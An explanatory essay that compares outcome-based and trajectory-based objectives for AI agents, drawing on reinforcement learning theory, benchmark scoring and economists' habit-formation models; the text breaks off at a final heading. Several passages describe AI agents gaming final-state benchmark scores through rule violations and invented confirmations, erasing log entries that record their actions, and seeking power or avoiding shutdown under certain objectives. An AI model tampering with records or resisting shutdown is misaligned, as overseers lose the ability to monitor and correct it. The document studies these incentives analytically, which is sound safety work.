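# Specifying AI objectives over trajectories rather than outcome states

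## What is the difference between an objective over outcomes and one over trajectories?

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, sending messages and running code. Its objective is the rule for ranking results. An objective over outcomes ranks them only by how things stand once the agent has finished. An objective over trajectories can take into account the whole course of events, including what the agent did, in what order, and what happened along the way. Economists have studied preferences about the course of events for decades, mostly in work on consumption, where the value of an income or a meal can depend on what came before it. Designers of AI agents face a related choice when they decide what to score.

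An outcome objective depends only on the final state, while a trajectory objective can also depend on how the agent got there, so it can rank two courses of events differently even if they end in the same state. For example, an agent tidying a shared drive might leave a colleague's file alone on Monday, then delete it at noon on Tuesday and restore it from a backup before the day ends. The drive holds the same files at the end of both days, so an outcome objective must give them the same score. A trajectory objective can score Tuesday lower because the colleague had no file that afternoon, or simply because the agent deleted something that was not its own.

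### The terms and the three forms

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, in as much detail as the model includes. For the shared drive, it might be just the list of files. An *action* is what the agent does at one step, such as deleting a file, restoring one, or waiting. A *trajectory*, or history, is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, or up to the present. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns each state either one action or probabilities for several actions.

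Most theory about learning agents fits these pieces into a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the odds of each next state depend only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) lists its six parts: the states, the actions, the odds of moving from one state to another, the odds of each starting state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number at least 0 and less than 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its full value.

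Actions have uncertain results, so the agent also needs a way to compare gambles. The usual method is *expected utility*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as an average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An outcome objective therefore penalizes Tuesday's deletion for its risk. If the backup fails one time in a hundred, deleting the file carries a 1% chance of an evening without it, which lowers the plan's score. But the objective ignores the deletion in the other 99% of cases, when the file is available that evening.

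The word "outcome" in that definition can mislead, because expected utility theory lets almost anything be an outcome. Its central theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that preferences obeying four axioms amount to maximising an expected utility. Subramani and colleagues point out that the theorem applies unchanged when each "outcome" is a complete trajectory. The theory therefore does not settle whether an agent's objective should cover end states or trajectories.

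Three forms of objective come up again and again:

- U(final state), the outcome objective.
- r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …, the *additive objective*, which sums a discounted reward for each step. Here s₀ and a₀ are the state and action at the start, s₁ and a₁ those one step later, and each reward r depends only on the current state and action.
- U(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), a score for the whole trajectory with no restriction on how it comes about.

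The additive form is enough to distinguish Monday from Tuesday. If the agent loses one point for every step at which the file is missing, Monday scores 0. On Tuesday the file is present when the agent deletes it, missing one step later when the agent restores it, and present after that, so Tuesday scores −γ, or −0.9 with the discount factor above.

It fails on something only slightly more demanding. Suppose the agent may delete the file if the colleague has agreed, and not otherwise. At step one the agent either asks, and the colleague says yes, or it waits. At step two it either deletes the file or waits. Asking changes nothing on the drive, so the state at step two is "file present" whatever came before. Under an additive objective, deleting instead of waiting at step two changes the total by

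γ × [r(present, delete) − r(present, wait)],

and nothing in that expression refers to step one. The owner of the drive wants the difference to be positive after a yes and negative without one. No choice of rewards can do that. The job needs a *history-dependent objective*, in which the value of a step depends on earlier steps (the technical literature also calls it non-Markovian).

| Objective | File left alone, or deleted and restored | File deleted with permission, or without |
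|---|---|---|
| U(final state) | Same score | Same score |
| Sum of discounted r(state, action) | Scores can differ | The deletion itself earns the same either way |
| U(whole trajectory) | Scores can differ | Scores can differ |

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) works out exactly when step-by-step rewards can express preferences over histories of observations and actions. If the preferences satisfy the four standard axioms, one can always define the reward for a step as the utility of the history with that step minus its utility without it. However, computing this reward can require a complete memory of the past. A fifth axiom removes that requirement, provided that the discount may vary from one step to another. In its simplest version, without discounting, the axiom considers two histories that each have a probability of one half. If the same extra step is added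 to the front of one of them, the agent must be indifferent as to which one gets it. The permission case violates this axiom because the agent would rather add "ask" before "delete", where it makes the deletion acceptable, than before "wait", where it achieves nothing.

Engineers like the additive form because it makes optimisation easier. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that under additivity the agent can ignore the part of the trajectory that is already fixed and optimise the rest on its own. The unrestricted form allows arbitrary functions of the trajectory, which Subramani and colleagues describe as generally intractable to optimise. It also cannot express every aim a designer might have. For example, a designer might want a course of events to happen with a probability of at least one half and not care about anything beyond that.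 An expected score over trajectories cannot express this aim, because a score high enough to favour the trajectory also favours making it ever more probable.

### Scoring today's agents

Standard tests for AI agents rely heavily on final states. A benchmark's scoring rule has the same form and limitations as an objective over outcomes, though it is not the agent's own objective. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has a language model serve simulated customers under a written policy, then compares the database at the end of the conversation with a goal state. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder successor built on the same principle and notes that, as a result, many different trajectories count as correct as long as they reach the target. It acknowledges in a footnote that this overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

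A score based on the final database can also miss rule violations along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, then checked the transcripts of the successful runs against the rules. Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a rule violation. An agent that skips an authorisation check or invents a confirmation gets the same score as one that follows every step. Some acts, such as looking up a record or telling a customer something false about the policy, don't change the database. The exact percentages deserve some caution because GPT-5 graded the transcripts and was also one of the three agents. But a score based on the final database misses any violation that doesn't change it, whoever grades the transcripts.

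Some evaluations also score whole trajectories. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) scores an agent's safety and helpfulness separately, each as a function of the user's instruction and the full sequence of actions and observations. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares outcome and trajectory scoring by using language models to audit a customer-support agent. One judge is given only the customer's goal and the agent's final answer, while the other is given every thought, tool call and observation and is told that "a right answer reached the wrong way is still a failure".

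### How much history a state can hold

So far the state has been only a list of files, which is why Monday evening and Tuesday evening match. If the state also includes the server's log, the backup system's access record and the colleague's memory of a bad afternoon, the two evenings differ. An outcome objective over these richer states can rank the two days differently, though it still depends only on the state in the evening.

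Designers deliberately include facts about the past in the state. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, splits the final state into a world state and a history state, and a task can attach conditions to either. One condition on the world state is that a phone service is connected, and one on the history state is that the agent diagnosed the cause of the fault. In the framework of Cao and colleagues, the state includes both the database and a session part, which holds facts such as whether the customer has passed the identity check. The same method works for the drive example. If the state records whether the colleague said yes, an additive objective can reward deletion with the colleague's approval and penalize it otherwise. The result is an *augmented state*, which is the current state plus a summary of the parts of the past that the objective needs.

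The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), observes that a traveller who goes round in a circle never returns to quite the same state, because they are older and have new memories. If the laws of physics are reversible, the distinction between outcomes and trajectories disappears. A complete description of every particle tonight would fix everything that happened today, so any ranking of histories would also be a ranking of final states. Ngo sets this aside because expectations about AI behaviour shouldn't depend on such low-level physics. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, calls it "kinda an irrelevant technicality". A simple preference for telling the truth right now would become an unfathomably complicated preference about the future positions of atoms if it were restated as a preference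 over final states.

At the scale people care about, states lose information about the past. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read a certain book in every year of the next thousand. Nobody could tell from the state of the world in any single year whether the author succeeded, because records of earlier readings may have been lost or forged. Another example, which Ngo credits to Rohin Shah, is a musician who wants to play a great song in its entirety. Playing only the last note, with a false memory of having played the rest, would not achieve that goal.

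Forgery matters more than loss when the agent can reach the records. A commenter on Byrnes's post imagined a logbook that records every event as it happens, so that a preference about histories becomes a preference about what the logbook contains much later. Byrnes replied that a perfect, tamper-proof logbook is just one way of building an agent with preferences over histories, but that if the agent can hack the logbook, it will. On the shared drive, an objective that penalises a deletion recorded in the final log gives the agent as much reason to erase the log entry as to leave the file alone. A rich state can therefore capture history only as well as its records resist tampering by the agent. The commenter doubted that anyone could falsify all the world's records consistently and in secret, which is probably right but less reassuring when the relevant records are on one server.

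The length of a step matters too. The same commenter gave the example of a school day. If each lesson is one state, a pupil who loves history class and finds a way to end up there has a preference over states, while a pupil who wants the breaks evenly spaced has a preference over trajectories. If the whole day is a single state, the even spacing becomes a feature of that state. Whether an objective counts as one over outcomes or over trajectories therefore depends on the model of the world.

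### How the world unfolds and what the agent does

A trajectory contains both states and actions, and people who talk about caring for "the path" may mean either. Trajectory objectives can therefore give an agent different incentives depending on which they penalize. Suppose the colleague's own script is about to delete the file by mistake. An objective that penalizes every hour in which the file is missing gives the agent a reason to stop the script, and perhaps to take away the colleague's permission to delete anything. An objective that penalizes only deletions by the agent gives it no reason to step in.

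In economics, Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) raises the second concern, arguing that preferences may be sensitive to the process of choice, including who makes it. Duty-based ethics is sensitive to this too. Ngo counts its followers among those who care about trajectories, and that seems right, but a sequence of world states is not enough for them unless it includes who did what. "Do not lie" differs from "keep the number of lies low" because it applies only to the agent's own lies.

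This ambiguity confused readers of a post by Byrnes, which argues that preferences purely about future states fit badly with an AI that lets people switch it off. The original version used "preferences over trajectories" for everything else an agent might care about, including even a rule such as "do not turn left at this moment". One commenter took the phrase to mean preferences about what happens in the physical world, and called them the purest form of consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter. Others asked whether trajectories could be reduced to states, since a state can include memories and records of what happened. Byrnes has since replaced the phrase with "other kinds of preferences".

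Three difficulties affect whether an objective over trajectories is a good one to give an AI agent. Scoring the path may deter the agent from doing irreversible damage on the way to its goal, or it may give the agent reasons to interfere with changes that other people make. When the value of a step depends on earlier steps, a plan that was best at first may no longer look best later. And if the objective measures the agent's results against a habit, an expectation or a record, the agent may find it easier to shift that standard than to improve its results.

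## Does a utility function over whole histories rule any behaviour out?

It does not. For anything an agent might do, someone can write down a utility function over histories that the agent maximises perfectly. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah popularised a simple recipe in 2018. Start with the agent's policy, which may take account of everything that has happened so far, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

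The utility of a history is the sum of these scores over all its steps. The agent's own policy scores 1 at every step. A policy that ever acts differently misses at least one point, so its total is lower. This method works equally well for a chess champion and a thermostat, because it doesn't depend on what the behaviour achieves.

Shah was answering an argument that many people in AI safety found persuasive. According to this argument, a very capable agent will have consistent preferences, because otherwise a trader could lead it through a series of swaps that cost it money and leave it where it began. An agent with consistent preferences maximises expected utility, and utility maximisers are dangerous because they gather resources and resist shutdown. The last step fails under Shah's construction, because if every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, we can't tell whether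 an agent will gather resources just from knowing that it maximises one. Shah still thought that developers were likely to build agents that pursue goals, but that is a claim about developers and training, which a theorem about consistent preferences can't establish.

### The twitching robot

Shah's best-known example is a robot that just twitches, such as one made by wiring a random number generator to some motors. The robot has no aim, but Shah's method still produces a utility function that it maximises.

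The robot that just twitches is easy to confuse with one that tries to twitch as much as possible. Suppose the battery holds enough charge for two twitches, and plugging in would take one step and allow ten more. An agent that maximises its number of twitches plugs itself in and has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. The robot that just twitches never takes the step of plugging itself in, so its battery runs out after two twitches.

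Shah's function describes that second robot only if the scoring handles the dead battery correctly. If scoring stops when the battery dies, twitching twice earns 2 points, while plugging in loses a point at the first step but lets the agent return to its usual policy and collect 10. A maximiser would therefore charge the battery, even though the function was meant to describe a robot that ignores it. One of Shah's readers noticed this and suggested scoring every step after the first departure from the policy as 0, so that plugging in earns nothing. Shah had been assuming histories that never end, in which a dead robot keeps scoring 1 for lying still. The original function works under that assumption, with a discount to keep the total finite. It is still a little alarming that such a small slip can create an incentive to stay powered.

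### Possible agents and likely ones

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be consistent with some utility function, but objects that this only concerns what is logically possible, whereas risk depends on which behaviours are likely. Pressure towards consistency can change those odds without ruling any behaviour out.

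The pressure towards consistency acts on the agent's internal preferences. In Grace's example, an assistant bot agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer can always describe this behaviour as consistent, since perhaps the bot just likes agreeing to things. But suppose its choices come from a preference for money and a preference for better memberships, which it weighs differently each time. Then both the bot and its owner have a reason to make the weighting consistent. Grace adds that competition may also favour agents that waste less.

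Grace expects an agent that makes its preferences more consistent to end up with preferences close to those it started with. If it values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will more likely settle on twelve than come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. That makes it more effective at getting what it already roughly wanted, and so more goal-directed. Grace offers this as a guess and doesn't know how strong the pressure towards consistency is, given that humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

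The argument has less force against preferences that depend on history but are consistent. Grace's own example is a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. These preferences contain no inconsistency for the creature to fix. The owner of an AI with such preferences may still want them changed, for example after refusing to pay $13 for a ball and then finding that the AI paid $15 because it was Tuesday.

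Training can exert a similar pressure. If developers reward an agent only for results, running in circles earns it less reward than going straight to its destination, so a preference for running in circles is unlikely to survive. This seems to me the most practical of the replies, and it is compatible with Shah's point because it relies on a fact about how developers train the agent.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez asks whether a utility function is a good way to predict a system. One program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world and pick whichever action best brings about the exact consequences that the twitching in fact has, but it would be much longer and predict no better. For a chess program, by contrast, asking what would win the game is usually easier than working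 through the code by hand. Fernandez proposes calling a system goal-directed when treating it as a utility maximiser gives the shortest or most useful prediction, and expects this to be true of most systems more intelligent than people.

Shah replied that the test proves too much, because many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, yet they have no reason to fear that it will take over. Another reader pointed out that applying the test requires working out what the system will do, and that one could then check directly whether it will deceive anyone.

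Fernandez also imagines being given the robot's utility function as a long, exact description of a world, with no mention of twitching. Anyone trying to bring about that world would want more computing power and want to stay switched on. That is plausible if the description covers only how things end up. If it covers the whole history, twitch by twitch, acquiring computers already departs from it.

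Another objection is that no real system could store an arbitrary function over histories. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ histories of fifty steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A function with no pattern would need a separate entry for each history. This rules out almost all mathematically possible functions, but not the twitching robot's, because "always twitch" is a short rule. A function can be simple without describing a goal, so the objection needs some further reason to think that simple functions mostly describe goals.

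### Counting the objectives that favour more options

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that certain means, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, help with so many different goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates two claims in Nick Bostrom's standard statement of this idea. The first is that these means would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that agents will therefore pursue them, which is harder to show because agents usually care about several things at once. For example, money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it.

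The AI researcher Alex Turner and colleagues turned the idea into theorems in 2021. They define the power of a state s, as Thorstad sets it out, by

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)] over possible reward functions R.

Here V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state has more power if an agent there can do well under many different reward functions.

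The theorems then compare actions by reassigning any reward function's values among the states in every possible way. If, after relabelling states, one action gives the agent every option that another does, and the agent can't reach either set of states by another route, then at least as many of the reassigned reward functions favour the first action as favour the second. These models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reassignments favour avoiding it.

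A small decision tree shows how much this depends on what the objective ranks. A machine has a screen and two buttons, and the agent presses a button three times. If it presses left first, the screen goes dark and stays dark whatever it presses next. If it presses right first, the screen stays on, and each later press shows red (left) or green (right). For simplicity, assume that no two results tie, so every objective is a ranking with one result at the top.

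An objective over final states ranks three results: dark, red and green. In four of the six possible rankings, the top result requires keeping the screen on.

An objective over *observation histories* ranks whole sequences of what the agent sees. If the agent turns the screen off, it sees only darkness. If it keeps the screen on, it can see red twice, green twice, or one of each in either order. There are 120 ways to rank these five histories, and 96 of them favour keeping the screen on.

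An objective over *action-observation histories* also includes the buttons pressed, so pressing left three times differs from pressing left once and right twice, although the screen is dark in both cases. The screen stays on in four histories and goes dark in the other four, and exactly half of the 40,320 possible rankings of these eight histories favour keeping it on.

| What the objective ranks | Results with screen off | Results with screen on | Share of rankings that favour "on" |
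|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Observation histories | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Action-observation histories | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

The gap widens quickly with time. If the agent has ten presses after the first, there are 1,024 possible sequences of colours, and the share for observation histories rises to 1,024 in 1,025. The other two shares stay the same. In Turner's own example, which uses a screen of 100 by 100 pixels and fifty steps, staying on leaves 10¹⁹⁶ observation histories available, compared with one for shutting down.

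The even split in the last row comes from a symmetry. Swapping each history that starts with right for one that starts with left turns any ranking that favours pressing right first into one that favours pressing left first, and vice versa, so the two groups are equally large. Turner concludes that an agent with a randomly chosen function of this kind will tend to look as though it is twitching at random. The argument assumes that each action has a fixed result. Turner doubts that chance would create much bias towards particular actions, but did not work that case out.

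In a small experimental parallel from computer chess, Beal and Smith found that a program which scores positions at random plays better the further it looks ahead. A move that leaves more positions available is more likely to lead to the highest random score, so the program tends to choose moves that keep its pieces mobile, which is good chess strategy.

### Which trajectories did Turner mean?

A commenter on Byrnes's post about AIs that let people switch them off cited Turner for the view that preferences over trajectories lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. That matches Turner's result for observation histories (4/5 compared with 2/3 in the example). Turner also suggested that giving a random utility function over observation histories to AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, might be far more dangerous than giving a random reward function to an optimal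 reinforcement learner.

But the same work by Turner finds no general tendency to seek power once the histories include actions. The commenter had physical events in mind, whereas Byrnes also counted the agent's own actions as part of a trajectory. Turner's findings therefore support the commenter only for trajectories of physical events.

The line between them can also move without any change in the agent's behaviour. If the screen displays a list of the buttons pressed so far, even when dark, each of the eight sequences of presses produces a different observation history and a different final state, so all three shares become one half. As with the log on the shared drive, a more detailed record makes information about the past part of the present state.

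### How much the counts can predict

Adding a list of buttons to a screen can remove the pull towards staying on, so it is unclear how much we can learn about real agents by counting states. Thorstad presses this point by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In the button example, turning the screen off might let the agent choose among five shades of grey. Five of the seven final states then lie on the "off" side, and most rankings favour shutdown. Either this is a real prediction, and designers have an easy way to make agents shut down, or a sensible agent would regard the greys as much the same, and counting states was a poor guide all along.

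Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what a shuffled version of those values would favour. If someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100, it is not just luck that the numbers aren't reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more shuffles that favour crime, but hardly makes the person more likely to commit a crime.

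Turner has made some of the same concessions. Designers don't choose a separate reward for every state of the world. Pac-Man rewards eating dots, and no designer would write most of the rules produced by shuffling that reward across states. Turner's later work therefore counts only objectives built from features that a designer might plausibly use. The result still depends on which features are chosen. If objectives depend only on whether the screen is lit, staying on leads to one result and shutting down to the other, so there is no longer a majority of objectives that favour staying on. Giving simpler functions more weight could also change the proportion that favour it. Shah sketched an argument that the tendency to favour staying on would survive this weighting, then withdrew it, but still expected something similar to hold in practice.

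In 2023 Turner went further, calling the result about observation histories correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, because real agents don't follow optimal policies and the rewards used in training are not the agent's goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to instrumental convergence. It finds that power is a convergent goal to varying degrees under several formal definitions, but argues that such results are more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

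Half of the rankings over action-observation histories still favour keeping the screen on, so the even split is not a safety result. Any objective over final states or observation histories is also an objective over trajectories that ignores the rest of the trajectory. For example, the trajectory objective "one point for every green picture" gives the agent a reason to keep the screen on, while another, "one point for pressing left first", gives it a reason to turn the screen off. Specifying objectives over trajectories only fixes their domain, so the agent's incentives depend on which restricted class of objectives the designer chooses within it.

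## What do economists know about preferences shaped by habit?

In economists' models of habit, people value what they consume by comparing it with what they are used to. A $40 dinner is a treat for someone who normally spends $15 and a disappointment for someone who normally spends $60. Such an objective depends on history, but only through a single number, the level the person is used to. This makes its incentives much easier to work out than those of an arbitrary function over histories.

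This meaning of "habit" differs from the everyday one. Zhou (2019) distinguishes it from a routine triggered by a cue, such as reaching for a phone when it buzzes, and from path dependence, which people sometimes confuse with it.

### The habit stock

The number that carries the past is the *habit stock*, h, a running average of consumption. It changes each period by the rule

h(t+1) = a·h(t) + (1 − a)·c(t),

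where c(t) is consumption in period t and a, a number between 0 and 1, sets how long the memory lasts. Suppose a = 0.8 and someone used to 10 units a week starts consuming 20. The habit stock rises to 12 after one week, 13.6 after two and 14.9 after three. Last week's consumption has a weight of 0.2 in the average, the week before that 0.16, and a week ten weeks back about 0.03. Nobody has to remember the separate weeks, because the old stock and the latest consumption are enough to compute the new stock.

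In 1990, George Constantinides made utility depend on the difference between consumption and habit, u(c − h), and Andrew Abel made it depend on their ratio, u(c/h). Many later models include a parameter b for the strength of the habit, u(c − b·h), so that setting b = 0 removes it.

The two forms treat consumption below habit very differently. For someone used to 10 units who now has 5, the difference is −5 and the ratio is 0.5. The utility functions economists usually put into the subtractive form, such as the square root, are undefined for negative numbers and infinitely steep at zero. As Angoshtari, Yu and Yuan (2024) explain in *Optimal consumption under loss-averse multiplicative habit-formation*, consumption must then stay at or above habit forever, and the person must start out rich enough to sustain it. Naryshkin and Davison (2018), in *Utility Function and Optimum Consumption in the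 models with Habit Formation*, sum this up as "additive=addictive". With the ratio form, consuming half of what one is used to is unpleasant but possible, whatever one's starting wealth.

Angoshtari and colleagues also study a version of the ratio form in which a small shortfall from a standard lowers utility a lot and each further cut lowers it less. When wealth drops below a threshold relative to habit, the best plan is to stop consuming entirely until it recovers. An AI agent with a score of this shape might do nothing in a bad week, because slightly substandard work would score little better than no work.

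### Why the order matters

A small example shows how a habit changes the ranking of whole streams. Let the score for each period be

u = √(c(t) − 0.5·c(t−1)),

so the memory lasts one period (a = 0) and the habit has strength 0.5. Consumption just before the start was 4, and every stream below uses 18 units in total.

| Stream | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
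| 4, 6, 8 | √(4 − 2) = 1.41 | √(6 − 2) = 2.00 | √(8 − 3) = 2.24 | 5.65 |
| 8, 6, 4 | √(8 − 2) = 2.45 | √(6 − 4) = 1.41 | √(4 − 3) = 1.00 | 4.86 |
| 6, 6, 6 | √(6 − 2) = 2.00 | √(6 − 3) = 1.73 | √(6 − 3) = 1.73 | 5.46 |

The habit term makes the rising stream score highest of the three. Without it, the level stream would score highest and the other two would tie. The best possible division rises even more steeply, at about 4.1, 4.9 and 8.9, and scores 5.70.

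The reason is that early consumption raises the standard for later periods. An extra unit in period 1 raises the standard for period 2 by half a unit. Making up for that takes an extra half unit in period 2, which raises the standard for period 3 by a quarter. Being one unit further above the standard in period 1, and staying just as far above it later, therefore takes 1.75 extra units in total. In period 2 it takes 1.5, and in the last period just 1, since there is no later standard to raise. A planner who understands this consumes less early and more at the end.

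The ratio form can take this to an absurd extreme. Naryshkin and Davison consider a person whose yearly score is log(c(t)/c(t−1)), with no discounting. When the years are added up, each year's consumption counts once as a gain over the year before and once as the standard for the year after, so everything cancels except

log c(N) − log c(0),

where N is the last year. The best plan is to save practically everything until then. On paper the objective depends on history, but in effect it scores only the final step. Naryshkin and Davison also computed less extreme cases, in which a person spreads $1 million over 20 years. A one-year memory still produced huge jumps in the first and last years, and only a memory of every past year gave a smooth path. Anyone who plans to score an AI agent on its improvement since last time should check for this cancellation.

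### Rational addiction and its rival

Becker and Murphy (1988) argue in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that addicts are usually carrying out a sensible plan, in the sense that they look ahead and maximise stable preferences. Their model keeps a stock S of past consumption, which grows as the person consumes and decays at a rate δ. For a harmful good, a larger stock makes any given amount less satisfying (tolerance) but makes an additional unit more valuable.

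In the square-root example, higher past consumption lowers the utility of current consumption and raises the gain from an additional unit. After a period of consuming 4 units, consuming 6 gives a utility of 2.00, and a seventh unit would add 0.24. After a period of consuming 8, the same 6 units give only 1.41, but a seventh would add 0.32.

That isn't enough to make someone addicted, because a far-sighted person also counts the future harm. For Becker and Murphy, the full price of a cigarette is its price in the shop plus the money value of what smoking it will do to later enjoyment and earnings. They call a person potentially addicted if consuming more now leads to consuming more later. Near a steady level of consumption, this happens when

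(σ + 2δ)·F_cS > −F_SS.

Here F is the person's utility at a given moment, including the effect on earnings, and σ is the person's discount rate. F_cS measures how much a larger stock raises the value of extra consumption, and −F_SS measures how quickly the harm from the stock worsens as the stock grows. Addiction to a harmful good is more likely when the person is impatient or when the effects of past consumption wear off quickly, because both reduce the discounted future harm.

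If past consumption increases the desire to consume strongly enough, the steady level of consumption becomes unstable. Someone slightly above it consumes more and more, while someone slightly below it consumes less and less until they stop. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why people tend to smoke either a lot or hardly at all, and why people end strong addictions abruptly, or "cold turkey".

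The theory assumes that people know how today's consumption will change tomorrow's tastes, though they may care little about the future (very heavy discounting still counts as rational). One testable prediction is that a smoker who learns that cigarettes will cost more next year will start cutting down now, because a smaller habit will cost less to maintain. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, estimated the model on demand for cigarettes and found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more myopically than others.

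A rival account keeps habit formation but drops the assumption that people foresee how their tastes will change. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) collects evidence that people exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. In the three-period example, the standard starts at 2 (half of 4). Someone who expects it to stay there will divide the 18 units evenly, consuming 6 in the first period, and score 5.46. A planner with full foresight would consume 4.1 in the first period and score 5.70. The paper shows that people with habits and projection bias consume too much early in life and, as time passes, decide to save less than they had planned.

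### Paying people to put down their phones

Both accounts predict that a temporary change in consumption will have lasting effects, but they differ over whether people will prepare for a change they know is coming. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested this with an experiment in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they had American adults install an app that recorded their phone use, and analysed the results for 1,933 of them. They offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The offer lasted three weeks, and participants heard about it three weeks before it began.

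While the payments lasted, the paid group used these apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, a fall of 39%. The gap shrank to 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended and to 12 minutes in the three weeks after that, as we would expect from a decaying habit stock.

With full foresight, the participants would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day while waiting for the payments to start, to enter the paid period with a weaker habit. In the second half of the wait, they cut it by about 2 minutes a day, or 12% of the predicted amount. The researchers left the first half out of this estimate because the reduction was larger then, whereas the theory predicts a larger reduction in the second half.

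The participants had forecast the lasting effect of the payments quite accurately. They knew that using their phones less would make it easier to use them less later, but they hardly acted on this knowledge. Neither theory neatly fits this behavior. Becker and Murphy's planner would have acted on the forecast, while the people Loewenstein and colleagues describe would have got it wrong. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people are aware of their habits but choose as if they weren't paying attention to them.

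The experiment also let a separately chosen group set daily time limits on their apps. Access to the limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, and 78% of the group still had limits tight enough to restrict their use at the end, although nobody paid them to. Using a model that combines the results, the researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. Habit formation roughly doubles this figure, which would otherwise be about 24 minutes, because giving in today increases the temptation tomorrow.

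The 31% estimate is less certain than the direct measurements because it depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and the decay of the habit. The participants were also volunteers in the first months of the pandemic. The model predicts that the time limits' effect will grow as a person's habit weakens, but the effect shrank slightly. In a later summary, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that short videos have become far more popular since the experiment, and that a habit alone needn't make anyone worse off, since it may reflect learning or an investment with later benefits.

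### How strong are habits?

Estimates of the strength of habit, b, vary widely. Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2017), in *Habit formation in consumption*, collected 597 estimates from 81 published studies and found a mean of 0.4. The average was 0.6 in studies of national totals and 0.1 in studies of individual households. The gap was still 0.5 after they controlled for 30 other differences between the studies.

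The strength of habit greatly affects how much it matters whether a stream rises or falls. In the three-period example, the rising stream beats the falling one by 1.17 points if the strength is 0.6, but by only 0.10 if it is 0.1.

Part of the difficulty is how researchers get these numbers. They commonly test whether consumption growth in one period predicts growth in the next, after allowing for factors such as income and interest rates. A positive link suggests that people adjust slowly because of habit. But goods that last create a negative link, since someone who bought shoes this month is unlikely to buy more next month. In an earlier version covering 567 estimates, Havránek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2015) found that studies using monthly data reported habit strengths about 0.3 lower, probably for this reason. Estimates based on other people's consumption averaged 0.66, while those based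 on a person's own past consumption averaged 0.27, and just 0.03 in household data.

Household studies also have weaknesses, since they often cover short periods and only part of spending, such as food. Still, slow adjustment in national spending totals seems weak evidence about anyone's tastes, because anything that delays spending would produce it, such as people being slow to notice a change in income. The phone experiment is more convincing on this point because random assignment created the difference in past use. But its lasting effect might also come from something other than taste, such as online friendships that lapsed while people were away.

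### When choices reveal a habit stock

Rozen's *Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation* (2010) sets out axioms for when choices reveal a subtractive habit. Its central idea is to wean people off a habit by compensating them for it.

Ann and Ben both have the square-root utility above, but Ann has just consumed 4 and Ben has just consumed 8. Ben's standard is 2 units higher, so he needs 2 extra units in the first period to be as satisfied as Ann. Those 2 units raise his next standard by 1, so he then needs 1 extra unit, then a half, then a quarter. With this shrinking supplement, Ben ranks all future plans exactly as Ann does without it. An observer who finds the supplement has measured the difference between their habits from choices alone. In the working-paper version, Rozen shows that being able to wean people in this way with a unique supplement characterises linear habits.

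Rozen also distinguishes habits that respond to weaning from habits that persist. Ben can be weaned, because the supplement he needs halves every period. If his utility were u(c − h), with the full running average as his standard, the supplement would never shrink, because consuming it would keep his habit as high as before.

The test is hard to run in practice because it requires choices made by the same person after different pasts. Economists have to compare people they assume to be alike, or randomly assign people different experiences before they choose, as Allcott and colleagues did. The test is easier for developers of an AI agent, who can give identical copies different histories and compare their choices.

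### Putting a habit into an AI agent's objective

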